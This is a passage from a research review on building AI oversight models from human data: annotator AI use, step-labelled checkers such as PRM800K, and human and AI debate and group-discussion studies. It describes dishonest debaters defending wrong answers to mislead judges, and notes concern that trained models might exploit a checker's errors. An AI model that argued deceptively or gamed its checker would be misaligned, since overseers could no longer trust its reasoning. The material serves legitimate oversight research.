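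The improvement is hard to interpret because the test comments came from the same version of the dataset as the training comments. Rewritten comments are easier to predict, whether or not they are better criticism. In the fully rewritten dataset, 74 per cent of comments begin with "consider", and Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may have inflated the score. The repetition can't account for the whole gain, since only 6 per cent of comments in the partly rewritten dataset begin that way, but other stock phrasing could have helped there too.

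Rewriting can also change what a reviewer said. One reviewer asked, with some swearing, which number the code should return for an invalid ID. The full rewrite turns this question into a recommendation to return 0 and adds a reason the reviewer never gave, that 0 would be consistent with error-handling conventions. Such rewriting puts machine-written reasons into a human record, which other researchers are trying to prevent.

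### Which remedies work

Asking annotators not to use AI is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who had been asked for AI use, compared with four of the 50 who hadn't, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Payment also does little to enforce the request. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 reviewed submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions, and the workers were paid for all of them.

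Blocking copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, though a rougher estimate still put it at 27.5 per cent or more. With pasting blocked, 29 per cent of the answers were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some participants also seem to have disabled the script that blocked pasting. Wu blocked pasting too in the swapped-answer experiment and still got a lot of vague praise, so a block doesn't ensure that people think of a reason themselves.

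Catching machine-written text afterwards is unreliable. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed machine-written answers, and 28 of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support filtering by speed. Six of the 44 researchers kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

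Choosing the right people looks more promising. Xu and Malkin's largest effect by far was the difference between the two platforms. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the 5 per cent of workers who used ChatGPT most often would have cut the affected share from 1.0 to 0.4 per cent. A developer would first have to identify those workers, perhaps by logging typing and pasting over many tasks, since one suspicious answer is weak evidence.

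To address skimming, de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer. They didn't test this, but Xu and Malkin's check did at least identify a group of careless respondents. To address declining agreement, Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within about 48 hours, or label the same items together in live online sessions. Live sessions would probably raise agreement, but if the annotators can confer, the extra agreement isn't evidence of better labels. They also suggest repeating a few early items in every batch, which is a better option because it would reveal drift and could also catch people who contradict themselves.

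Repeated items can't catch an annotator who makes the same mistake every time. A developer also needs some verdicts from a more reliable source than the annotators. Wu could detect 20 per cent corruption every time, and 10 per cent corruption in 64 per cent of comparisons, by comparing against a clean model, which hardly anyone has. A few hundred pairs with carefully checked verdicts would be easier to get, and Wu's results suggest that many of them should be close calls.

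## What models learned from step-by-step human reasoning

Careful people working in good faith still make many mistakes on hard problems, so even clean records contain plenty of failed reasoning. A developer has to decide whether and how a model should learn from these failures.

### What people say while they think

In the Game of 24, players use ordinary arithmetic to combine four numbers between 1 and 13 to make 24. Wurgaft and colleagues gave 640 players ten puzzles each, with three minutes per puzzle. Software prompted anyone who fell silent, but about a fifth of the recordings still contained nothing relevant. After removing these and making some smaller exclusions, they had 4,947 recordings from 541 people.

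Thinking aloud did little harm to people's performance. Those who did it solved 49 per cent of the puzzles and took about seven seconds longer than a comparison group that wasn't told to, which solved 53 per cent. The difference in success rate could be due to chance, and both groups found the same puzzles hard.

Players solved only 20 per cent of the 29 puzzles that require division, compared with 59 per cent of the rest. Nearly half of the people who failed a division puzzle never tried dividing. Players also rarely worked backwards from 24, for example by trying to make 3 and 8, although those who set one such subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none.

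The collection in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* covers more everyday problems, such as working out why a friend takes two days to answer texts. Its low share of correct transcripts, 507 out of 1,346, may partly reflect an odd grading standard. A language model, GPT-4.1, passed each person's answer if it rated the answer at least as good as a reference answer. For problems without a checkable answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference. Some of the 836 failures may therefore be sensible answers that GPT-4.1 rated below Claude's.

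Neither study trained a model on its recordings, so we can only infer what a model would learn from them. A model that imitated the Game of 24 players would often overlook division. It might learn more from the failures than from the successes, because players who failed tried more operations and so probably said more, and plain imitation trains the model on every word.

Keeping only the successful recordings would skew the training data towards easy puzzles. Division puzzles make up about 15 per cent of the Game of 24 set but, at the success rates above, would make up only about 5 per cent of the successful recordings. The model would therefore be trained on very few examples of the skill that people most often lacked.

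Filtering solutions by their final answers also lets bad reasoning through. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to count the ways to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The correct answer is nine. The model correctly found the three combinations with both algebra and geometry, but then counted the same three twice more and missed the six with only one of them. Its total was still nine, so a filter would keep the solution. The researchers read ten of this model's solutions with correct answers and judged four fundamentally flawed. They also read ten solutions with wrong answers to the same questions and found only minor problems in six.

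An oversight model needs examples of mistakes, so discarding human failures is a particularly bad idea when training one. But human failures may not prepare it well for checking machines. In *Cognitive Foundations*, people's correct transcripts scored 77 per cent higher for logical coherence than their incorrect ones, and people who went on to give a wrong answer sometimes said that they were bad at that type of problem. Models' correct reasoning scored only about 10 per cent higher than their incorrect reasoning. An oversight model that learned to treat confusion and self-doubt as signs of error would miss many fluent machine mistakes.

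### Solutions by people and solutions by models

People can also write out their reasoning for a model to learn from. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and describe their thinking in great detail. The volunteers revised the solutions three times, first adding headings such as "But wait...", then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order someone might discover them.

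The researchers trained a model called Qwen2.5-32B to imitate each version, and separately to imitate solutions to the same problems by QwQ, a model built for long reasoning. They then tested it on 256 competition problems:

| Training set (50 solutions each) | Average length in tokens | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| Human, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% |
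| Human, fourth version edited by a model | 1,367 | 10.0% |
| QwQ, right answers | 3,444 | 19.3% |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.2% |
| QwQ, stock phrases removed | 3,279 | 18.7% |
| QwQ, shorter solutions | 2,421 | 19.7% |

Without any training, the same model scored 5.4 per cent when its prompt included 20 of QwQ's solutions. Training on the human solutions therefore added almost nothing to its score.

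The table rules out some explanations. Length isn't the reason, because QwQ's shorter solutions were briefer than the human ones and still worked nearly four times as well. Correctness doesn't explain the difference either, since the human solutions were all correct and QwQ's wrong solutions were at least as useful as its right ones. Phrases such as "but wait" made little difference, whether they were removed from QwQ's solutions or added to the human ones.

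Style probably explains part of the gap. Du and colleagues point out that several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own way, which makes it hard to learn from only 50 examples. Having a model edit the solutions roughly doubled the score. But a consistent machine style isn't enough. When the researchers used thousands of solutions by an ordinary model from the same family, the score only reached about 12 per cent. Those solutions were much shorter than QwQ's, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, something about how QwQ explores a problem seems to matter, and nobody has identified what it is.

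Chandra and colleagues tested the role of style more directly, using smaller models and the human solutions that come with standard datasets. On grade-school problems, an 8-billion-parameter model that imitated the human solutions scored 39 per cent. It scored 58 per cent after imitating a larger model's solutions that reached the right answer, and 59 per cent after imitating those that reached the wrong one. The researchers think models learn more easily from text that resembles what they would write themselves. To test this, they had the larger model paraphrase human solutions to competition problems without adding any detail. Training on the paraphrases raised one student model's score from 17 to 20 per cent and a bigger one's from 30 to 37 per cent, the bigger model's best score on any training set.

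But the paraphrases were only about 3 per cent easier for the student to predict, a small change to explain gains like these. The paraphrasing may have helped by making the solutions clearer. *Hint Tuning* (2026) supports the resemblance theory better, because its student learned more from its own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

When solutions share a style, their correctness matters a lot. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write deliberately terrible solutions, with invented formulas, and mixed them with solutions it had written that reached the right answer. As the share of terrible solutions rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, the student's score fell from 23 per cent to 18, 14, 12 and 8. All these mixtures were about equally easy for the student to predict, and easier than the human solutions. So a familiar style makes a solution easier to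 learn from, but training on bad reasoning still lowers the student's score.

Right answers also mattered more in Countdown, which is the Game of 24 with other targets. One student model reached 36 per cent when trained on solutions with right answers and 16 per cent when trained on solutions with wrong ones. That dataset has no human solutions, and the volunteers in Du's study knew the answer by the time they wrote. Nobody seems to have compared machine reasoning with speech recorded while people were still searching for an answer. The recordings of Wurgaft and colleagues would allow that comparison, which would be useful.

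A model trained on demonstrations can also copy a habit without learning the skill behind it. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a model's reasoning grew longer after such training, mostly on problems it got wrong. Its failed attempts grew from an average of 9,406 tokens to 12,477, apparently because it copied the wordiness of the demonstrations.

All these scores count only final answers, which may be unfair to human solutions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) also had people check the reasoning. A model that imitated human solutions got 22.3 per cent of grade-school problems wrong, and a model rewarded only for right answers got 23.5 per cent wrong. But among the problems each model got right, the imitating model used faulty reasoning 11.4 per cent of the time and the rewarded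 model 19.8 per cent. Raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so this gap is uncertain. If it's real, human solutions can teach a model sounder reasoning, which an overseer needs, even when they don't teach it to get more answers right. However, all the models compared here were trained to solve problems, not to judge solutions.

### People marking steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained overseers in the same project, using human step labels. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's attempt, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. Steps before the mark were labelled correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect. After dropping annotators who disagreed too often with others, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560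 solutions.

To use the checker, they had a model attempt each problem 96 times and let the checker's scores decide which solution to submit. They compared it with a simple vote among the 96 answers and with a checker trained only on whether final answers were right:

| How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
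| Checker trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Checker trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both checkers helped a great deal, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. The checker trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels more often (85 per cent) than with its own training labels (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise sound steps because that is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. In other fields, a manipulative step might well leave a customer satisfied.

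*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were correct but made no progress. Before starting the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test solutions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time. The researchers continued to mix test solutions into the work and removed labellers whose labelling quality fell too far.

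Because obvious mistakes teach a checker little, the researchers used their best checker so far to find wrong-answer solutions that it rated highly. They had people label those solutions, retrained the checker and repeated the cycle. In a separate simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. The method needs an answer key to identify which highly rated solutions are wrong. Labellers saw the right answer too, which helped them clear up their own misunderstandings, but someone who knows that a solution fails may also be quicker to mark a correct step as wrong.

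In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution. In the coat example, a labeller would mark Answer B's addition as negative and not label the subtraction that relies on it. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule so that the comparison with outcome supervision would be fair. Both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one.

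The trained checker's score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities it gives to the separate steps. Invented figures for the coat question might look like this:

- Solution A: 25 per cent off £80 leaves £60 (0.97). Ten per cent of £60 is £6 (0.98). The coat costs £54 (0.99).
- Solution B: 25 and 10 make 35 per cent off (0.15). That is £28 (0.90). The coat costs £52 (0.95).

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so one doubtful step can give it a low score even when the other steps score well. Solution A scores 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.94, and Solution B scores 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.13, so the system submits A.

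Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. Twelve steps at 0.97 each score 0.69, while three less certain steps at 0.90 each score 0.73. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, which would reverse that ranking, but the product worked best on their problems. The product may suit current reasoning models less well, because they often make a mistake and then correct it, and a strict product would stay low even after the correction.

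The system solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems when this checker chose from as many as 1,860 attempts at each. The checker beat both majority voting and a checker trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 for the checker trained on final answers and 61.3 for voting. The step labels didn't cover chemistry or physics, so this is some evidence that what the checker learned applies beyond the kind of problems it was trained on.

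The two large checkers had learned from different solutions, so the difference between them may not be due to the labels alone. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small checkers on identical solutions, using the large step checker in place of human labellers. The checkers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The results also suggest why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference, since a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels had an advantage only when there were more of them. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains an error somewhere, so a checker learns very little from being told that another attempt failed.

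Neither study gives much evidence about how reliable a step checker remains when another model is trained against it. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues used theirs for reinforcement learning, but on simple problems, and they weren't looking for whether the trained model exploited the checker's errors.

### Step labels without people

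Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, so researchers soon looked for alternatives. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common one, Monte Carlo estimation. A language model finishes a partial solution many times, and the share of attempts that reach the known answer becomes the label for the last step of that partial solution. To find the first mistake in a ten-step solution, software can test the middle step, then the middle of whichever half must contain the mistake, and so on. This takes three or four tests instead of ten.

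The label measures whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from that point, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. A strong model that continues from "25 and 10 make 35 per cent off" might correct the error and reach £54 in five attempts out of eight, so the false step would score 0.63. A correct first step in a very hard problem might score zero because the model can't finish the problem. *SCAN* (2025), which tries to clean up such labels, describes the noise as considerable. The method also works only for questions with a known answer.

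A language model can also judge each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares all three sources of labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the checker trained on the human labels in PRM800K did best with the least data, 264,000 examples. A checker trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a model came second, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels came last despite having the most data. At choosing the best of several solutions, the checkers trained on human and model labels were nearly equal, averaging 64.9 and 65.3.

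A checker can often choose among solutions with only a rough sense of quality, since it just has to rank a good one above a bad one, but to find a mistake it has to locate the step where the argument goes wrong. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the checker trained on model labels accepted 95.4 per cent of the correct solutions but found the error in only 22.3 per cent of the faulty ones. A developer who tested it only on choosing among solutions would miss this weakness.

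Human judgement may not explain all of PRM800K's advantage, since its solutions differ from those in the other datasets as well as its labels. Lightman and colleagues had filled it with convincing mistakes, which they estimated to be more useful than random ones. A fairer test would have people, a model and the Monte Carlo method label the same solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for checkers of this kind.

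### When the work is a proof

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so Monte Carlo labels don't work and a checker has to judge the argument. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues used mathematicians' scores for whole proofs and for the checker's criticisms instead of step labels. They then used the checker to train a proof-writing model, which they rewarded for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it.

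With a lot of computing time per problem, the system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. It's unclear how much the mathematicians' scores contributed, because the results depend on the whole system, including a strong starting model. But the results show that a fairly modest human record, a score and a grade for the criticism, can be used to start training a checker for work that has no answer key.

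Models have since gone much further. *Cognitive Foundations* cites a 2026 proof by OpenAI of blow-up in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But a model that can prove hard theorems may not be reliable at checking proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), experts recorded whether each proof was valid and, if not, where it went wrong and why. A model gets credit only if both its verdict and its criticism agree with the experts'. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100. Two others accepted more than 95 per cent of the valid proofs but correctly identified what was wrong with less than a third of the invalid ones. On average, scores were 9 points higher when only the verdict counted, so models often rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reason, which nobody would have seen without the experts' notes. Newer models may do better.

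Hundreds of thousands of routine human step labels are probably no longer worth buying for school or competition mathematics, where models can label for each other and answer keys can be used to catch many of their mistakes. A small set of expert labels on difficult, convincing errors is still valuable for testing a checker, and perhaps for starting its training in a new field.

When someone can write the whole argument in a formal language such as Lean, developers don't need those labels to decide whether the proof is valid. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the result, and a developer can use it as a reward without training an oversight model.

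People still need to check that the formal statement matches what everyone meant. Lean could confirm that 80 × 0.75 × 0.9 is 54, but it could also confirm that 80 × 0.65 is 52, so someone has to know that the shop takes its second discount off the reduced price. Most of the work that developers want to oversee, such as a diagnosis, a contract or a plan for a hospital, consists largely of steps like working out how the discount applies. This work also usually has no answer key, so labellers couldn't rely on one as they did for PRM800K, and a developer couldn't use one to select the convincing mistakes.

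## What models learned from debate and discussion transcripts

Someone without an answer key can still hear the arguments for and against a claim before judging it. Debate transcripts record people weighing arguments in this way, and discussion transcripts record people working towards an answer together. Both can show someone changing their judgement because of what another person said, which written solutions and step labels don't show.

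### The New York University debates

Michael and colleagues collected their debates at New York University in 2023. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team, six of the researchers, and a master's student trained in Jewish legal reasoning. The debaters had read the story but the judge had not, so they stood in for future AI systems that know more than their overseers.

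Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, in which the judge questions a single expert who has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would turn up about four times in a hundred. However, the consultancies began only after months of debates, when the mix of debaters had changed, which weakens the comparison. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, judges did about equally well in debates (78 per cent) and consultancies (80 per cent), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

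Judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs and for continuing only while they expected another round to improve the logarithmic score by more than the 0.05 penalty. Suppose a judge thinks, after the opening speeches, that one answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Reporting 80 per cent scores −0.32 if that answer is right and −2.32 if it is wrong, for an expected score of −0.72. Reporting 95 per cent lowers the expected score to −0.92, because the score for being wrong falls to −4.32. Reporting 60 per cent lowers it to −0.85. Now suppose the judge expects another round to leave them 95 per cent sure two times in three, and 50 per cent sure otherwise. Their expected score would rise to −0.52, or −0.57 after the penalty, so they should continue.

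Judges learned much less than that from real rounds. A round of human debate improved the judge's score by 0.09 on average, before the 0.05 penalty for each round. A round of consultancy improved it by only 0.01, which was less than the penalty. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. In consultancies, they would have scored higher by answering 50 per cent at the start and leaving, which scores −1.

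### What a transcript keeps, including the mistakes

In a debate about the coat, a judge might give Answer A a 40 per cent chance after the opening speeches, then ask whether the second discount comes off the full price. If one debater quotes the words "off the reduced price", the judge might move to 85 per cent. Unlike a bare verdict for A, the transcript would record the judge's question, the evidence given in reply and how far it moved the judge, so a model could learn which arguments deserve weight.

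The probabilities show what the judge believed, but sometimes the reason was bad. Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts, about two dozen of them in debates, and noted the causes, often more than one per debate. In 38 per cent of these debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29 per cent the dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition. Judges stopped after a single round in 25 per cent, and immediately after switching sides in another 8 per cent, so neither debater could answer the reasoning behind the verdict. In 46 per cent, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Judges were also overconfident, as they were right 88 per cent of the time when they were at least 95 per cent sure.

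A model trained to predict these judges would learn to stop early and be overconfident. A developer could instead train it to predict the right answers. But the stories are in the public domain, so the model may have been trained on them already and could learn to answer from memory while ignoring the debate. Michael and colleagues think that training on the human judges' probabilities might help with this, but they aren't sure it would be enough. That seems right to me, because a human judge who has never seen the story has only the debate to go on.

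Michael and colleagues recount two earlier studies with human debaters, which Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022 on questions from the same collection. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Those judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, could not question the debaters and heard at most one rebuttal. The New York researchers changed all three conditions together, so their success doesn't show which change mattered.

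### A trained judge and a trained debater

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the New York transcripts to train both a judge and a debater. Their judge started as GPT-4-Turbo, which gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers trained it further to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence in 851 debates and 760 consultancies, some from New York and the rest from a later project by Khan and colleagues in which language models did much of the arguing. On transcripts kept out of training, it became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence came closer to how often it was right.

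This result is the most direct evidence in this area that an oversight model can learn from people judging arguments. The model improved even though roughly a tenth of the human verdicts were probably wrong. But it was trained to produce only a verdict and a number, so the result doesn't show whether it would have learned more from the judges' questions and comments.

The debater started as a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from the New York debaters and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo. It then debated copies of itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed, whether or not the side was correct. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to seven times the difference between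 the scores, gave a target for how strongly the debater should prefer the first speech to the second. If the first speech leads to 80 per cent confidence and the second to 60 per cent, the target is 0.80. If the scores are 62 and 60 per cent, it is only 0.53, so the debater learns little from near-ties.

The debater that had only imitated transcripts won 31 per cent of its debates against other saved versions of the same model, and the fully trained debater won 67 per cent. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when the fully trained debater argued both sides. This is encouraging, because a debater that had learned to win by trickery should have lowered the judge's accuracy.

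The 31 per cent doesn't measure what human transcripts are worth. The other versions in that tournament all started from the imitating model and then received extra training, so it was bound to look weak beside them. Human speeches also made up little more than a fifth of the debate text the imitating model learned from. The researchers didn't report a debater trained without the human speeches, or one that skipped imitation and went straight to self-play. The human transcripts may therefore have been essential to the later versions, or GPT-4's speeches alone may have worked just as well.

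Arnesen and colleagues did test how much the arguing itself contributed, by varying what the judge read. These are averages over the saved versions of each model:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant defending one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

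Most of the advantage of debate came from hearing both sides. The consultants in the third row never saw each other's arguments, so rebuttal can account for at most the last two points. Single-turn debates, which had no rebuttal, produced equally accurate verdicts. One printed debate, about whether a family is travelling to colonise planets or to make money, may show why. In the second round, each debater simply accuses the other of misinterpreting a quotation, and one then offers the grandfather's complaint about the family's vehicle as further proof that the trip is about money.

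If rebuttals add so little, the main problem with the debates Parrish and colleagues ran is more likely that judges were allowed to skim the story than that the debates were short. A model judge may use rebuttals differently from a person, though.

### People who start with a belief

Judges in New York had no prior opinion about the stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who already held relevant beliefs. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies. For instance, a judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. People recruited online chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with the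 wrong general belief.

The five experiments produced 507 human judgements. Some people then discussed the debate in groups of two to four with a coordinator, or with two AI models. The researchers also regrouped some individual answers to see how panels would have voted.

| Procedure | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
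| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Panel vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Panel vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The improvements for debate alone and for the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. But the headline rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because this group happened to start below the 50 per cent that guessing would score. Some people who had guessed badly the first time would have improved just by guessing again. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, and the final figure isn't clearly better than guessing in a group this small, or than the result for consultancy.

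The confidence ratings may be more useful to a developer than the averages. Of the people who read a debate on their own or before a discussion, 61.3 per cent were right afterwards, but among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0 per cent were right. If a dataset keeps these ratings, a developer can give less weight to low-confidence verdicts, as the weighted vote did.

Panels of people gained almost nothing from discussion after the debate. Nobody in the room knew the facts, so the panels had perhaps already learned what they could from the arguments.

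After reading debates, some AI judges became more accurate and others less. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers also wrote true or false beliefs into the judges' instructions. Among judges given false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds for strong reasons, so a judge that kept its answer may simply have been following the first instruction.

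Panels of AI judges were no more reliable. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of three that could disagree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven drawn from different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but those judges also had different personas, so either difference could explain the gain.

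Carro and colleagues prompted all these AI judges and didn't train any of them on human records, so the study shows a gap between people and prompted models that such training might or might not close. The title can also mislead, because the larger commercial models ended with 79 to 96 per cent accuracy when they had no assigned belief, well above the people. Their pretraining data probably included the facts, which left them less to gain from a debate. A developer wouldn't want these models to copy human verdicts that were right 58 per cent of the time. People's willingness to drop a wrong belief when they hear a good argument against it might be worth copying, and a model would need training data with their answers from before and after the debate to learn that.

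### Groups solving a card puzzle

In a discussion, unlike in a debate, nobody has to defend an assigned answer. For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) recorded 500 small groups discussing the Wason card selection task, a classic puzzle in psychology. Participants see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick A and 4. The correct answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

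Each person answered alone, discussed the puzzle in a text chat, and answered again. The share who were right rose from 11 per cent to 33 per cent. In 43.8 per cent of the groups where somebody ended up with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Those groups devoted slightly more of their messages to reasoning than groups that had a correct member from the start (43.8 per cent, coincidentally the same figure, against 37.8 per cent), and slightly more to questions that prompt others to think. This puzzle suits discussion unusually well, because anyone can check the argument about the 7 once they hear it. That may be why talking helped here and did not help the panels discussing supersonic airliners.

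The researchers trained a simple classifier, a very small oversight model, to predict which discussions had improved the group's answers. It scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It may have learned a shortcut, since basic statistics such as the number of messages and words were enough to score 0.65. Another model, trained to label each message as a prompting question, a contribution or neither, was right 87 per cent of the time on the card puzzle and 71 per cent on discussions about spotting deepfakes. So some of what it learned about how people talk carried over to a new task, but the test had only 110 messages, and recognising a question is easier than judging whether it was a good one.

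A model that could ask a group the right question at the right moment would be valuable, but people in DeliData do this only about three and a half times per discussion, which Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) found too sparse for training. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, they gave stretches of the human discussions to GPT-4o, which wrote and scored interventions to produce 68,618 training pairs. Two people who checked 50 of the DeliData test pairs nearly always agreed with each other about which intervention was better, and the researchers report that GPT-4o's preferences matched human judgement. The model still learned what GPT-4o rated as a helpful question, even though the conversations were human. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) used GPT-4o to generate the card-puzzle dialogue as well.

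### When models hold the discussion

Generated discussions are easy to produce, but they differ from human ones in ways that matter to an overseer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026; not the Shao who trained the proof checker) replayed 100 DeliData groups with prompted models. Each model started from one participant's first answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the model groups in ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but a second one based on submitted answers gave almost the same gaps.

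Agreement was no guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, hiding the other models' messages cut full agreement on the original puzzle from 87 to 31 per cent, and agreement on a wrong answer from 32 to 5 per cent. Much of the agreement on wrong answers in that mode therefore came from the models influencing each other.

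*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) also compared DeliData with groups of prompted models. The models followed the majority more than people did, settled sooner, and often never mentioned a card that only one of them had picked. But in the 56 human groups where everyone started with a different answer and one person was right, 79 per cent finished with at least one person still wrong, compared with 51 per cent of the equivalent model groups. A model that learned to imitate whole human discussions would therefore be trained on many examples of people failing to adopt a correct answer.

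Training on human discussion can reduce excessive agreement among models. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four people chatting about their opinions rather than competing. They trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to predict each person's next message, then had groups of models hold whole discussions. On a six-point scale, the spread of privately reported opinions within each group fell by 0.10 among people, 0.34 among models without this training, and 0.06 among trained models. The trained models also came closer to people on topics absent from their training, and two other model families showed the same pattern.

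In one example, a participant distrusted the mainstream news at both the start and the end. The untrained model playing this person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained model stayed distrustful. The trained model matched the participant more closely, but the topics have no answer key, so nobody can say whether the stubbornness was good judgement. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, likewise trained models on transcripts of court hearings, school boards and town councils, and measured success by how closely the models resembled the real speakers. An overseer needs to resist a majority that is wrong and give way to one that is right, but a model can copy people's average resistance without being able to tell whether the majority is right.

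### Persuading and judging

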